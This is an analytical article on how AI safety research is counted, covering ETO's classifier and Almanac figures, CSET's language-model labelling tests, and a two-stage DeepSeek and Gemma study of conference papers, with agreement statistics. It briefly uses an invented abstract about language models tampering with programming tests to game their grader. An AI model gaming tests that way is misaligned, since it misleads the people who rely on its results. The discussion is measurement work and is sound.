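These scores imply that safety articles made up about 31% of the test. For every 100 safety articles, the classifier found about 80, missed 20 and wrongly labelled 29 others as safety. Its F1 of 88.7% on the other class implies that it also correctly rejected about 195 articles, so there were about 224 non-safety articles for every 100 safety articles. Safety articles are far rarer in AI research as a whole, so the classifier's precision there could be quite different.

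The test was also fairly small. If ETO split the hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, the validation set contained about 420 of them, including about 130 on safety. Sampling error alone would then make the precision and recall uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction.

In the full corpus, an article counts as safety only if the AI classifier and the safety classifier both accept it. If the AI classifier does not recognise an article on the oversight of medical algorithms as AI research, the safety classifier is never run on it. Both classifiers need an English title or abstract. The corpus covers all academic subjects, and just over half of its articles have no abstract in any language, so the safety classifier probably classifies some AI articles by their titles alone.

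### The published counts

ETO built the classifier for its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends that opened in May 2023 (*Introducing Research Almanac*, 2023). It has since published two estimates of safety research's share of AI research. Readers can calculate a third from the counts and percentages by country in the current Almanac.

| Publication years | Safety articles | Share of AI research | Safety articles with US authors |
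|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (calculated) | About 3% (calculated) | 21% |

The first estimate comes from *The state of global AI safety research*, where ETO also reported that the yearly number of safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. In a companion post, *The state of global AI research*, ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles for the same years and reported that their yearly number grew by 121%. Dividing the rounded safety total by the rounded AI total gives 2.5%, so the published 2% was probably rounded down. Safety articles increased to 4.15 times their 2017 number and AI articles to 2.21 times theirs. Safety's share therefore nearly doubled in five years, which a single percentage for the whole period doesn't show.

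The news site Semafor reported the 2% figure in April 2024 under the headline *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research on the topic*. It also reported that safety accounted for 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021. The other 98% includes much applied work, so it is not all capabilities research. In *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, ETO counted nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, about a tenth of all English-language AI research.

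*Still a drop in the bucket* gave the second estimate, 312% growth between 2018 and 2023. It also said that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and that ETO's numbers are estimates.

For 2019–2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and gives their share as 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000. Its Almanac page on AI research lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors as 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million. Allowing for the rounding of both percentages, safety's share is between 2.9% and 3.2%. The same pages show large differences between countries:

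| Country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in both of the largest producers. In the United States, it grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 35% for all AI research. In China, the figures were 365% and 119%. These counts leave out articles published only in Chinese.

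The Almanac's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, with 93 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although the tenth company, Baidu, has only 76. The broad definition of safety probably raises Bosch's count, since it covers the reliability of driving systems. The corpus consists of journal articles, conference papers, preprints and similar publications, so it would miss research that a laboratory publishes only on its own website. An article count also gives a short workshop paper the same weight as a project that took a large team a year.

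### Why the releases are hard to compare

Given the growth rates, part of the rise from 2% to about 3% between releases probably reflects real growth in safety research's share. Some of the difference is rounding, and ETO also changed the corpus it used to calculate the figures.

In 2025, *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* described three changes to Georgetown's Merged Academic Corpus (MAC). Georgetown stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of the publications previously in the corpus. It replaced most of the affiliation data from outside databases with the output of its own system for matching authors to organisations and countries. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and some publication counts fell as a result. Georgetown also revised its classification of research fields. The corpus's change log dates the updates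 to 16 October 2025.

ETO found that the loss of Web of Science was fairly even across regions and fields and had no notable effect on overall figures. That is reassuring about the global share of safety research, though a loss that is even across broad fields could still affect a subject as small as safety disproportionately. Figures for individual countries are much less comparable. The second estimate implies about 13,500 safety articles with American authors for 2018–2023, while the current Almanac has 11,829 for 2019–2024. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count. The corrected affiliations probably account for much of the difference.

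The fall in the American share from 40% in the first estimate to 30% in the second is just as hard to take at face value. The two periods overlap by five years. If the share for those years had stayed near 40%, fewer than one in five of the safety articles from 2023 could have had American authors. More likely, the data for the earlier years changed as well.

Databases take time to add new publications, and ETO warns that the latest two years in the corpus may be materially incomplete. An early count for 2024 will therefore tend to be too low, as will a growth rate that ends in that year. A later release may report more articles for 2024 only because databases have added the missing records.

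An analyst who wants to measure a trend should take all the years from one release. ETO makes this possible by publishing its labels for individual articles. According to its *Documentation* for the Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex, anyone can download a table that marks each work in OpenAlex, an open database of publications, as AI safety or not. The entry is blank if the AI classifier rejected the work. Outsiders can use the table to recount the articles for any period, or to read a sample and judge the errors themselves.

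### Whether ETO has retrained the classifier

There is no public sign that ETO has retrained the safety classifier since it launched in 2023. The corpus's change log, which runs to October 2025, records new subjects, data sources and field classifications, but no new safety model. In December 2024, Aiken and colleagues listed AI safety among CSET's existing classifiers and cited the 2023 definition. They reported updating the AI classifier and building new ones for cybersecurity, language models and chip design. In *New features*, ETO still described its safety model as trained with weak supervision, while a commercial language model labelled articles on the newest topics.

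Unless ETO has made an unannounced change, its safety classifier still uses rules written by early 2023 to sort articles published in 2024 and later. The set of articles it receives has changed, because the updated AI classifier selects them.

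## Georgetown's tests of language models as annotators

Researchers at CSET tested whether a general language model could label papers from a written prompt, while ETO's safety classifier kept its 2023 rules. They published two projects in 2024. The first compared GPT models with a trained classifier at recognising AI research of any kind. The second used Google's Gemini to find papers on developing large language models and papers on designing and making computer chips. Neither project labelled safety research, but the label for papers on developing large language models is one of the few in CSET's data that could stand in for capabilities research.

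### Nine prompts for recognising AI papers

*AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which cost about 20 times as much to use. Each model received a paper's title and abstract and had to return a label, "AI" or "Non-AI", with a probability that the paper was relevant to AI. The correct answers came from arXiv's subject tags, so the papers' authors and arXiv's editors served as the experts.

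The nine prompts combined three personas with three sets of instructions. The personas were a reader, a researcher and a subject-matter expert in AI. The shortest instructions only described the task. The second set warned that some papers might belong to other technical fields, and added "please assign AI only if you are confident". The third set kept the warning and explained the probability more clearly. The persona made little difference, and the ranges below cover all three.

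| Model | Papers | Accuracy, short instructions | Accuracy, with warning | Accuracy, with warning and clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5,000 | 76–79% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 2,500 | 91% | 92–94% | 92–94% |

The paper's introduction credits both models with 94%, but GPT-3.5 reached only 92% in the detailed results.

About 84% of the papers in the full dataset had no AI tag, so a program that labelled every paper "Non-AI" would have been about 84% accurate. With the short instructions, GPT-3.5 was less accurate than that. The warning raised its accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points, presumably because GPT-3.5 had been labelling too many papers as AI. If all its errors at 78% accuracy were false positives, it would have labelled 38% of the papers as AI, compared with the 16% that were tagged as AI.

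GPT-4's best score was only two points below the 96% of a SPECTER model trained on the tags, but GPT-4 labelled about 6% of the papers without an AI tag as AI. Since AI papers made up 16% of the total, its precision works out at about 75% and its recall at about 94%, compared with 89% and 87% for the SPECTER model. GPT-4 would therefore have put AI's share at about 20%, while the SPECTER model would have come close to the true 16%. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may be gaps in the tags, since a physicist who uses a neural network may file the paper only under physics.

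The models also made more mistakes in some subjects than in others. GPT-4 recognised 99% of papers tagged as machine learning but only 84% of those on robotics, and GPT-3.5 recognised only 67% of papers on multi-agent systems. Toney-Wails and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's highest scores came partly from memorisation, because its training data may have included the same arXiv papers.

The probabilities were of little use for setting a decision threshold. Most were either 0.95 or 0.2, and GPT-4 gave a median of 0.95 to papers that it correctly rejected. It seems to have reported its confidence in its label instead of the paper's relevance to AI, which the researchers wanted.

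### Training a classifier on GPT's labels

Labelling a whole corpus with GPT would have been expensive, so Toney-Wails and colleagues had GPT label about 76,000 OpenAlex papers using their chosen prompt, then fine-tuned SPECTER on the results. Only 2.4% of the papers had the AI label. On papers held back for testing, the classifier had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.92. These scores measure its agreement with GPT, because GPT's labels were used as the correct answers.

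A separate test used about 51,000 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. The classifier trained on GPT's labels identified 82% of them as AI papers, and the one trained on arXiv's tags identified 73%. Toney-Wails and colleagues reported these figures as accuracy, but they treated every paper in the test as an AI paper, so the figures measure only recall.

The two classifiers were also trained on different papers. The non-AI examples from arXiv were in technical fields close to AI, while those from OpenAlex covered all of science, which may have given the second classifier a looser boundary. Two of its largest gains were at conferences on information retrieval (21% to 59%) and the web (21% to 45%), where many papers are arguably not about AI. Georgetown's results for classifiers trained on arXiv tags also vary by almost as much as the nine-point difference. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham reported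 81% in 2023, compared with 73% here, though perhaps on a different set of conference papers.

*Supervised Text Classification with LLM-Generated Training Labels* gives a cleaner comparison, using 14 labelling tasks from social science. The researchers trained the same models on about 1,000 labels from either people or GPT-4, then tested them on texts that people had labelled. For BERT, a widely used language model, the median F1 was 0.62 with human labels and 0.59 with GPT-4's. With GPT-4's labels, BERT missed fewer relevant texts (median recall rose from 0.54 to 0.74), but a larger share of the texts it flagged were wrong (median precision fell from 0.71 to 0.50).

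The same thing happened in a later project, *DeepDiveAI* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-plus to label about 880,000 research papers as AI or not, then trained BERT on those labels. The project tested both models on 1,963 computer-science articles whose labels AI specialists had checked.

| Labeller | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-plus | 91% | 93% | 21% |
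| BERT, trained on Qwen's labels | 77% | 99% | 63% |

These scores imply that about 69% of the test articles concerned AI. Qwen would have estimated the share at about 71%, and BERT at about 88%. When a second classifier produces the final count, it therefore needs its own test against human labels, even if the language model's labels have already been checked.

### Summarise, then classify

In the second project, CSET ran a commercial model directly on the papers it wanted to label. Aiken and colleagues needed this method only for language models and chips, since they could still train SPECTER on an arXiv tag for cybersecurity. Databases had been slow to add categories for language models. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025) observed that OpenAlex still lacked terms for many of the underlying technologies a year after ChatGPT's release.

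The labelling had three steps:

1. Existing software narrowed the search. Only papers that the AI classifier had accepted could count as language-model research. For chips, a paper's three highest-scoring subjects had to include chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science.
2. Gemini 1.5 Flash read the title and abstract and wrote a one-sentence summary. The researchers asked for the motivation, then the problem or task and the methods.
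3. Gemini used the summary to label the paper as relevant to the development of large language models, relevant to chip design and fabrication, or neither.

The invented abstract at the beginning describes a grader that catches language models tampering with programming tests. Gemini might summarise it like this: "To build a coding assistant that developers can trust, the paper trains language models with a grader that detects tampering." The second prompt would probably label it as language-model development, even though it is a safety paper under many definitions. The summary would leave out the finding that the models completed 12% more tasks, because the first prompt did not ask for results. This does little harm when the aim is to recognise a topic, but it would matter if analysts used the same method to separate safety from capabilities research by effect.

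Aiken and colleagues reported these scores, with the number of papers found since 2010:

| Topic | Method | Papers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model development | Gemini prompts | 58,764 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Chip design and fabrication | Gemini prompts | 1,198,381 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Cybersecurity | Trained classifier | 507,828 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

In *New features*, the Emerging Technology Observatory described the new method as about as reliable as its earlier ones. That fits the chip result, which is close to the cybersecurity result. The score for language models is much higher, but that topic may be easier to label because most papers about building language models are described that way in their abstracts. The test papers also differed between topics. CSET did not report running the prompts and a trained classifier on the same topic and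 the same papers.

### How certain a recall of 1.0 can be

Gemini found every paper about language models in the test set. This is weaker evidence if there were only a few such papers, and Aiken and colleagues describe the test set only as "a larger random sample" than the one they used to write the prompts.

If the true recall is r, the chance of finding all n relevant papers is rⁿ. The lowest recall that would still give a perfect result at least 5% of the time is 0.05 to the power 1/n. This is a one-sided 95% lower bound:

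| Relevant papers in the test | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

If 3% of the sampled papers concerned language-model development, the researchers would have had to label 1,000 papers to find 30 relevant ones. The recall of 1.0 also does not account for any language-model papers the AI classifier had wrongly rejected, if the sample came from papers it had already accepted.

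### Fewer hand labels, more dependence on the model

Prompting saved CSET a great deal of work. Its safety classifier had required 2,806 hand-labelled articles and 83 rules. To identify papers on language models and chips, staff labelled a small set of papers to develop the prompts and a larger set to test them. They still needed the test set to find out that Gemini was missing about a quarter of the chip papers.

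In return, CSET came to depend on a model that it does not control. It can keep a trained SPECTER classifier and rerun it for years, but Google decides how long a version of Gemini remains available. ETO's *Documentation* for its corpus still names Gemini 1.5 Flash, and CSET would need to test any replacement, since the errors could change. The wording of a prompt can also cause errors. Adding one warning to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 91%, from below what it would have scored by always giving the same label. An analyst without labelled papers would not have noticed that the original prompt performed so poorly.

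Current models can probably recognise a paper's topic more reliably than GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now old, but they still do better on some kinds of label than on others. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) compares how GPT-5.5 and human annotators label the purpose of sentences in the introductions of 32 papers. GPT-5.5 matched the humans on the two most common purposes and on sentences that point out a gap in earlier research. It fell furthest behind on sentences that claim a subject is important. A model judging authors' motives would need to interpret sentences like these, though the study did not test topic labels.

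### Language-model development as a stand-in for capabilities research

Most studies count all AI research that is not about safety as capabilities research. CSET's language-model tag has its own definition, and large language models account for much of the recent progress in general AI ability, so the tag allows a rough comparison with the safety label. In its latest update to the Almanac, the Emerging Technology Observatory counted more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, a little over twice the roughly 56,000 on safety. The yearly number of language-model articles grew by 886% over the period.

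Comparisons between countries depend heavily on the choice of denominator. The next table combines the Emerging Technology Observatory's language-model counts with its safety counts for 2019–2024.

| Country | Language-model articles | Safety articles | Safety articles per 100 language-model articles | Safety share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19,925 | 11,829 | 59 | 4.5% |
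| Germany | 3,303 | 2,588 | 78 | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 4,796 | 2,471 | 52 | 3.2% |
| China | 37,377 | 6,772 | 18 | 1.5% |
| India | 3,543 | 2,327 | 66 | 1.2% |

India ranks last of the five countries when the denominator is all AI research, but second when it is language-model research. Only 1.9% of India's AI articles have the language-model tag, compared with 7.6% of American ones. China is low on both measures.

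The two groups of papers in these ratios overlap, so the ratios do not compare safety with capabilities. ETO's *Documentation* for its open dataset lists separate true-or-false columns for language models and safety, so one paper can have both tags. The overlap could be large. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* reports that a group of papers on the security and safety of language models is among the 50 fastest-growing groups in its map of science. An analyst could use the open dataset to remove papers with both tags from the language-model count, but any safety papers the safety classifier missed would remain.

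Much other research on language models does not try to improve them. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues) surveys a rapidly growing literature on the models' limitations. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) found that submissions about language models to arXiv's computers and society section had grown twentyfold. Gemini should reject a study of how students use chatbots, because the prompt is about development. But the open dataset's documentation describes the tag more broadly, as marking papers "relevant to large language models", and a reader who relies on it could misunderstand what the count includes.

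Aiken and colleagues found 58,764 papers published since 2010, less than half of the current figure for 2019–2024 alone. Papers from 2024 that reached the databases late probably explain part of the increase, and ETO changed its data sources in 2025, so comparing the two totals does not give a growth rate.

The tag also misses most capabilities research on other kinds of AI, such as better robot control or image recognition, and it can't include work that companies keep private. The Almanac's top ten companies by number of language-model articles range from Microsoft, with 1,418, to ByteDance, with 347. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable language models, are not among the ten.

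## A two-stage language-model study of 69,290 conference papers

In November 2026, Silva and Oduro used language models to label safety research, which neither of Georgetown's prompting projects did. They covered 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They wanted to test whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, and they found no safety abstract that named a Black community. This required deciding which papers were about safety, and their method for doing so is also useful for measuring how much safety research exists.

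The collection covers four conferences on machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). The machine-learning conferences supplied 76% of the papers and the ethics conferences 2.5%. Silva and Oduro included only main-track papers and left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as well as tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which publish some tests of model safety.

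### Four classes and a narrow definition

Each paper went into one class, according to its main focus:

- **AI ethics:** harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.
- **AI safety:** understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons.
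- **Reliability and explainability:** robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models.
- **General machine learning:** everything else.

The last class includes work on learning theory, scientific applications, linguistic analysis and datasets as well as performance and efficiency, so it is not a capabilities class.

The definition of safety follows the frameworks in which leading AI developers list the dangerous capabilities that would make them add safeguards. Silva and Oduro chose it because it governs which risks companies act on. It is much narrower than ETO's definition. These rules settle the commonest borderline cases:

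| Subject | Counts as safety | Goes to another class |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | General insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models | Explanations for the people a system affects (ethics) |
| Adversarial robustness | Language models and agents | Narrow vision models (reliability) |
| Bias in language models | Papers that treat bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models | Other work on social bias (ethics) |
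| Privacy | Attacks that extract training data from language models | Privacy-preserving learning (ethics) |

The interpretability rule is looser than the rest of the definition. A paper on how a tiny network adds two numbers could count as safety without mentioning misuse or loss of control. The bias rule is strict, and Silva and Oduro acknowledge that it partly determines how research on race is classified. They therefore also recorded whether each abstract, regardless of its class, described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics.

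### Screening, then scoring

The labelling had two stages:

1. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model with downloadable weights, read every title and abstract and chose a class. Because its prompt favoured ethics or safety in doubtful cases, it kept 8,374 papers, or 12.1% of the collection. Of these, 5,202 were candidates for ethics and 3,172 for safety.
2. Another version of the same model read the candidates again with a prompt of about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of hard cases. It scored how central the concern of the class was to the paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal as important as the paper's others, and 3 for the main goal. Papers that scored 2 or 3 stayed in the study. This confirmed 2,182 safety papers, 69% of the candidates.

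The invented abstract about a grader that detects tampering would probably pass both stages. The screen would label it safety because it describes a method for stopping language models from gaming their reward. The longer prompt might give the paper a 2, since the researchers also want a better coding assistant. The paper would then count as one full safety paper, the same as a paper whose only aim is safety.

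Running the detailed prompt only on the candidates cost about 81% less than running it on every paper. If the detailed prompt costs 1 unit per paper, the two-stage method costs an average of 0.19 units per paper, of which 0.12 is for scoring the candidates and the remaining 0.07 or so is for the screen. The saving is large mostly because safety and ethics papers are rare. With the same prompts, a screen that kept half the collection would have saved only about 43%.

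This order also explains why the screen favours recall. The second stage can remove papers that the screen wrongly kept, but it cannot recover papers that the screen dropped. Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage, so if the screen found 95% of the true safety papers and the second stage confirmed 90% of those, overall recall would be about 86%.

Some papers also remain in the wrong class because Silva and Oduro did not reclassify papers that the second stage marked as belonging in a different one. A safety paper that the screen labelled as ethics could only keep that label or be dropped from the study.

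### A second model's labels

Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples of papers, using the same prompts with Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model from a different developer. For the screen, they drew 100 papers from each class and weighted the results to match the whole collection.

The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers, with a kappa of 0.89. Gemma would have kept 12.5% of the collection, close to the original screen's 12.1%. This agreement is strong, but less so than 98% suggests, because a program that dropped every paper would have agreed with the screen on 88%. The models disagreed on about 1,400 papers, a sixth of the number that the screen kept. This comparison treats ethics and safety as one group, so it does not count movement between them as disagreement. When Silva and Oduro compared all four classes, agreement was 95% and kappa was 0.85.

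The models were less consistent about how central the concern was to a paper. They had 85% agreement and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79, but a kappa of only 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61). These figures combine ethics and safety candidates, so they do not describe the safety papers alone.

### Why kappa was 0.46 and AC1 was 0.79

The following counts are invented, but they reproduce all three published figures:

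| | Gemma: stay | Gemma: remove | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: stay | 76 | 7 | 83 |
| DeepSeek: remove | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The models agree on 76 + 9 = 85 papers. Chance agreement is 0.83 × 0.84 + 0.17 × 0.16, or about 0.72, which gives a kappa of 0.46.

AC1 has the same structure but a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumed that labellers are certain about some cases and flip a coin for the others. When at least one labeller is guessing, the two agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often guessing happens, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the labels divide. Coin flips push the labels towards an even split, while a lopsided split suggests that the labellers mostly knew the answer. If p is the average share of "stay" labels, the estimated rate of guessing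 is 4p(1 − p), and chance agreement is half of that:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2p(1 − p)

In the table, p is 0.835, so chance agreement is only 0.28 and AC1 is 0.79.

Gwet was responding to the kappa paradox, in which labellers agree on nearly everything and still get a very low kappa. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people. Both say "positive" for 118, and they disagree about the other seven. They agree on 94% of cases, but kappa is slightly below zero, while AC1 is 0.94. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found similar gaps when three evaluators judged 57 clinical trials, and suggested that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

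Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, disagree. They point out that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two unrelated labellers would be expected to disagree. As one label becomes more common, this rate falls, so the same observed agreement produces a higher AC1. In their example, two raters each say "positive" 90% of the time and agree on 80% of cases, which is the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

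In the invented table, two models that chose papers at random would agree on 72% of them, giving a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.62. The published AC1 of 0.79 is therefore less impressive than it looks to the many readers who would take 0 to mean chance agreement. Vach and Gerke also warn against applying kappa's verbal scale to AC1, so 0.79 should not be read as "substantial" agreement.

Kappa is more useful than AC1 here because the second stage is meant to find papers to remove. Of the 24 papers in the table that at least one model would remove, both would remove only nine. The high AC1 mostly reflects agreement about papers that stay. A high AC1 can also be misleading, as in a study by Zec and colleagues. Their evaluators had an AC1 of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.23 on trial design, but Zec and colleagues thought the evaluators had favoured the most common design partly because they lacked the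 expertise to recognise the others.

The candidates' 77% pass rate explains only part of the low kappa. If both models had passed 77% and agreed on 85%, kappa would have been 0.58. The actual kappa of 0.46 implies that pass rates in the weighted sample averaged about 83%, perhaps because Gemma was more lenient or the sample happened to contain clearer cases.

### One author's review of the disagreements

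One of the two authors, an AI engineer with some knowledge of ethics and safety, labelled every case where the models disagreed on something the findings relied on, making 131 labels on 124 papers.

| Disputed label | Disputes | Author sided with the study's label |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop at the screen | 30 | 12 |
| Central enough to stay | 34 | 29 |
| Mentions harm to people | 32 | 25 |
| Three labels concerning race | 35 | 30 |
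| All | 131 | 96 |

The overall rate of 73% is a poor guide to the safety count, which depends only on the first two rows. In those rows, the author sided with the study in 41 of 64 disputes (64%). DeepSeek was usually right in the disputes about centrality, but Gemma was usually right in those about the screen.

All 18 of the screen's mistakes were papers it should have dropped. Some were about statistical bias, some about the security of narrow models, and some about game theory with fairness only as a motivating example. The sample contained 200 papers the screen had kept, so at least 9% of those were mistakes. Silva and Oduro had accepted such errors in advance because they expected the second stage to remove borderline papers.

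However, reviewing only disagreements cannot produce an accuracy figure. The FDA, the US regulator of medical products, calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises makers of diagnostic tests against using it to estimate accuracy. The practice can show which of two tests is right more often, but not by how much, because both tests may be wrong when they agree. The FDA suggests also checking at least some of the cases where the tests agree against a reliable standard. For Silva and Oduro, that would mean asking experts to label a random sample of the papers, including ones that both models had dropped.

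The most important unknown is how many safety papers the screening missed. In the 30 screening disputes, DeepSeek never dropped a paper that the author would have kept. That is encouraging, but the author labelled a dropped paper only if Gemma disagreed with the decision, and the sample included only 200 of the 60,916 dropped papers. Even if someone read 200 randomly chosen dropped papers and found no safety research, they could not rule out a rate of 1.5%, or about 900 missed papers, compared with 2,182 confirmed ones. Calculating the method's recall or precision would require an expert-labelled set, which the study lacks.

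Because the study used only one reviewer, it also couldn't measure how consistently different people would apply the definition. Two specialists might disagree about whether a paper on adversarial prompts treats safety as a main goal or a side note. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this limit and that they did not check for papers that both models got wrong.

### Errors that two models share

A second model would be a better check if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of cases that both models get wrong as:

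both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model misses 10% of safety papers and their errors are uncorrelated, both would miss the same paper 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.26, this rises to 3.3%, and comparing their labels would reveal none of these shared errors.

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, then read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading them, the correlation was 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. Using different families helped very little, since both models accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. A second method showed no improvement. Choosing Gemma to check DeepSeek was sensible, but it probably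 left many shared errors. The models also read the same abstracts under the same prompts, so a badly worded rule would mislead both.

Adding more models would have limited benefit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

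*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, autumn 2026) describes an experiment in which three models diagnosed why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The kappas between models ranged from 0.76 to 0.78, but those between the models and the agreed human labels ranged from 0.52 to 0.60. Cohn and colleagues had deliberately chosen many difficult cases, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary ones. Still, a kappa of 0.89 between DeepSeek and Gemma is weak evidence of how closely either would match a panel of experts.

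Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) are more optimistic in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They had 13 models and three trained people label texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with people about as often as the people agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on texts that the people also disagreed on. They therefore recommend using disagreement between models to choose texts for human review and to improve the written rules.

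The results conflict less than the titles suggest. The two human raters in the tutoring study had a kappa of 0.59 before discussing their differences, about the same as the models' agreement with the final labels. Disagreement between models is a good way to find ambiguous papers, which supports Silva and Oduro's decision to review those cases, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is correct.

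### The rise from 0.5% to 6.4%

The confirmed safety papers, as a share of all accepted papers, were:

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Safety's share of papers grew about 13-fold from 2020 to 2025. In 2025 it passed the share for ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. The number of safety papers grew 38-fold, partly because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

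Silva and Oduro checked whether the rise could be a side effect of the screen's bias toward keeping papers. They found that the share of candidates and the share of confirmed papers rose in parallel, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points apart. The totals imply an average gap of 1.4 points for safety. The agreement between the two series is good evidence that safety's share rose by around six percentage points.

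The 13-fold growth is much less certain. If the gap was 1.4 points in every year, the share of safety candidates rose from about 1.9% to 7.8%, only a fourfold increase. The second stage would then have removed about three-quarters of the safety candidates in 2020 but fewer than one in five in 2025. Silva and Oduro conclude that safety papers became more committed to safety as the field grew. That may be true, but the low starting point depends on the centrality score, which they call their weakest label.

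The interpretability rule also affects the level of safety's share. If interpretability and the small related subject of monitoring had gone into another class, safety's share in 2025 would have been about 4.3%. Interpretability accounts for 761 of the confirmed papers, more than any other subject, followed by red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with 422 and alignment training with 398. Control, deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for only 28. In 37% of the safety papers, the abstract did not describe any harm.

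Over all six years, the confirmed papers make up 3.1% of the collection. ETO's counts for 2019–2024 imply a similar share, about 3%, but ETO applied a broad definition to AI research of every kind, while Silva and Oduro applied a narrow one to ten selective conferences.

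## The same 4,317 papers labelled by two studies

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of an earlier study that had sorted many of the same papers. The two sets of labels mostly matched on which papers were about AI ethics, but Silva and Oduro gave the safety label to only 27% of the papers that had it in the earlier study.

The earlier labels come from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. Roytburg and Miller first had to decide which papers belonged to each field. They then found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field.

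### Keywords, then Gemini

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The collection includes some workshop papers and demonstrations but leaves out the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, which had not yet reached the databases they used. They then sorted the papers in three steps:

1. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, taken from surveys of the two fields, and kept every paper that matched at least one. This left about 11,800 papers.
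2. They gave these to Gemini 2.5 Flash in batches of eight. For each paper, the model decided whether the main topic was safety, ethics or neither, and gave its confidence and a reason. It kept 6,442 papers.
3. They gave each remaining paper a score, which was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the number of keywords of both kinds.

A score of 1 made a paper "pure" safety and a score of 0 made it "pure" ethics. For example, a paper that matched "reward hacking", "human feedback" and "transparency" would score 2/3 and count as mixed, because "transparency" is on the ethics list. This produced 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

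The score depends on vocabulary and does not use Gemini's choice between safety and ethics. It can also be erratic because some keywords overlap. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a simple text search would count "AI transparency" towards both safety and ethics.

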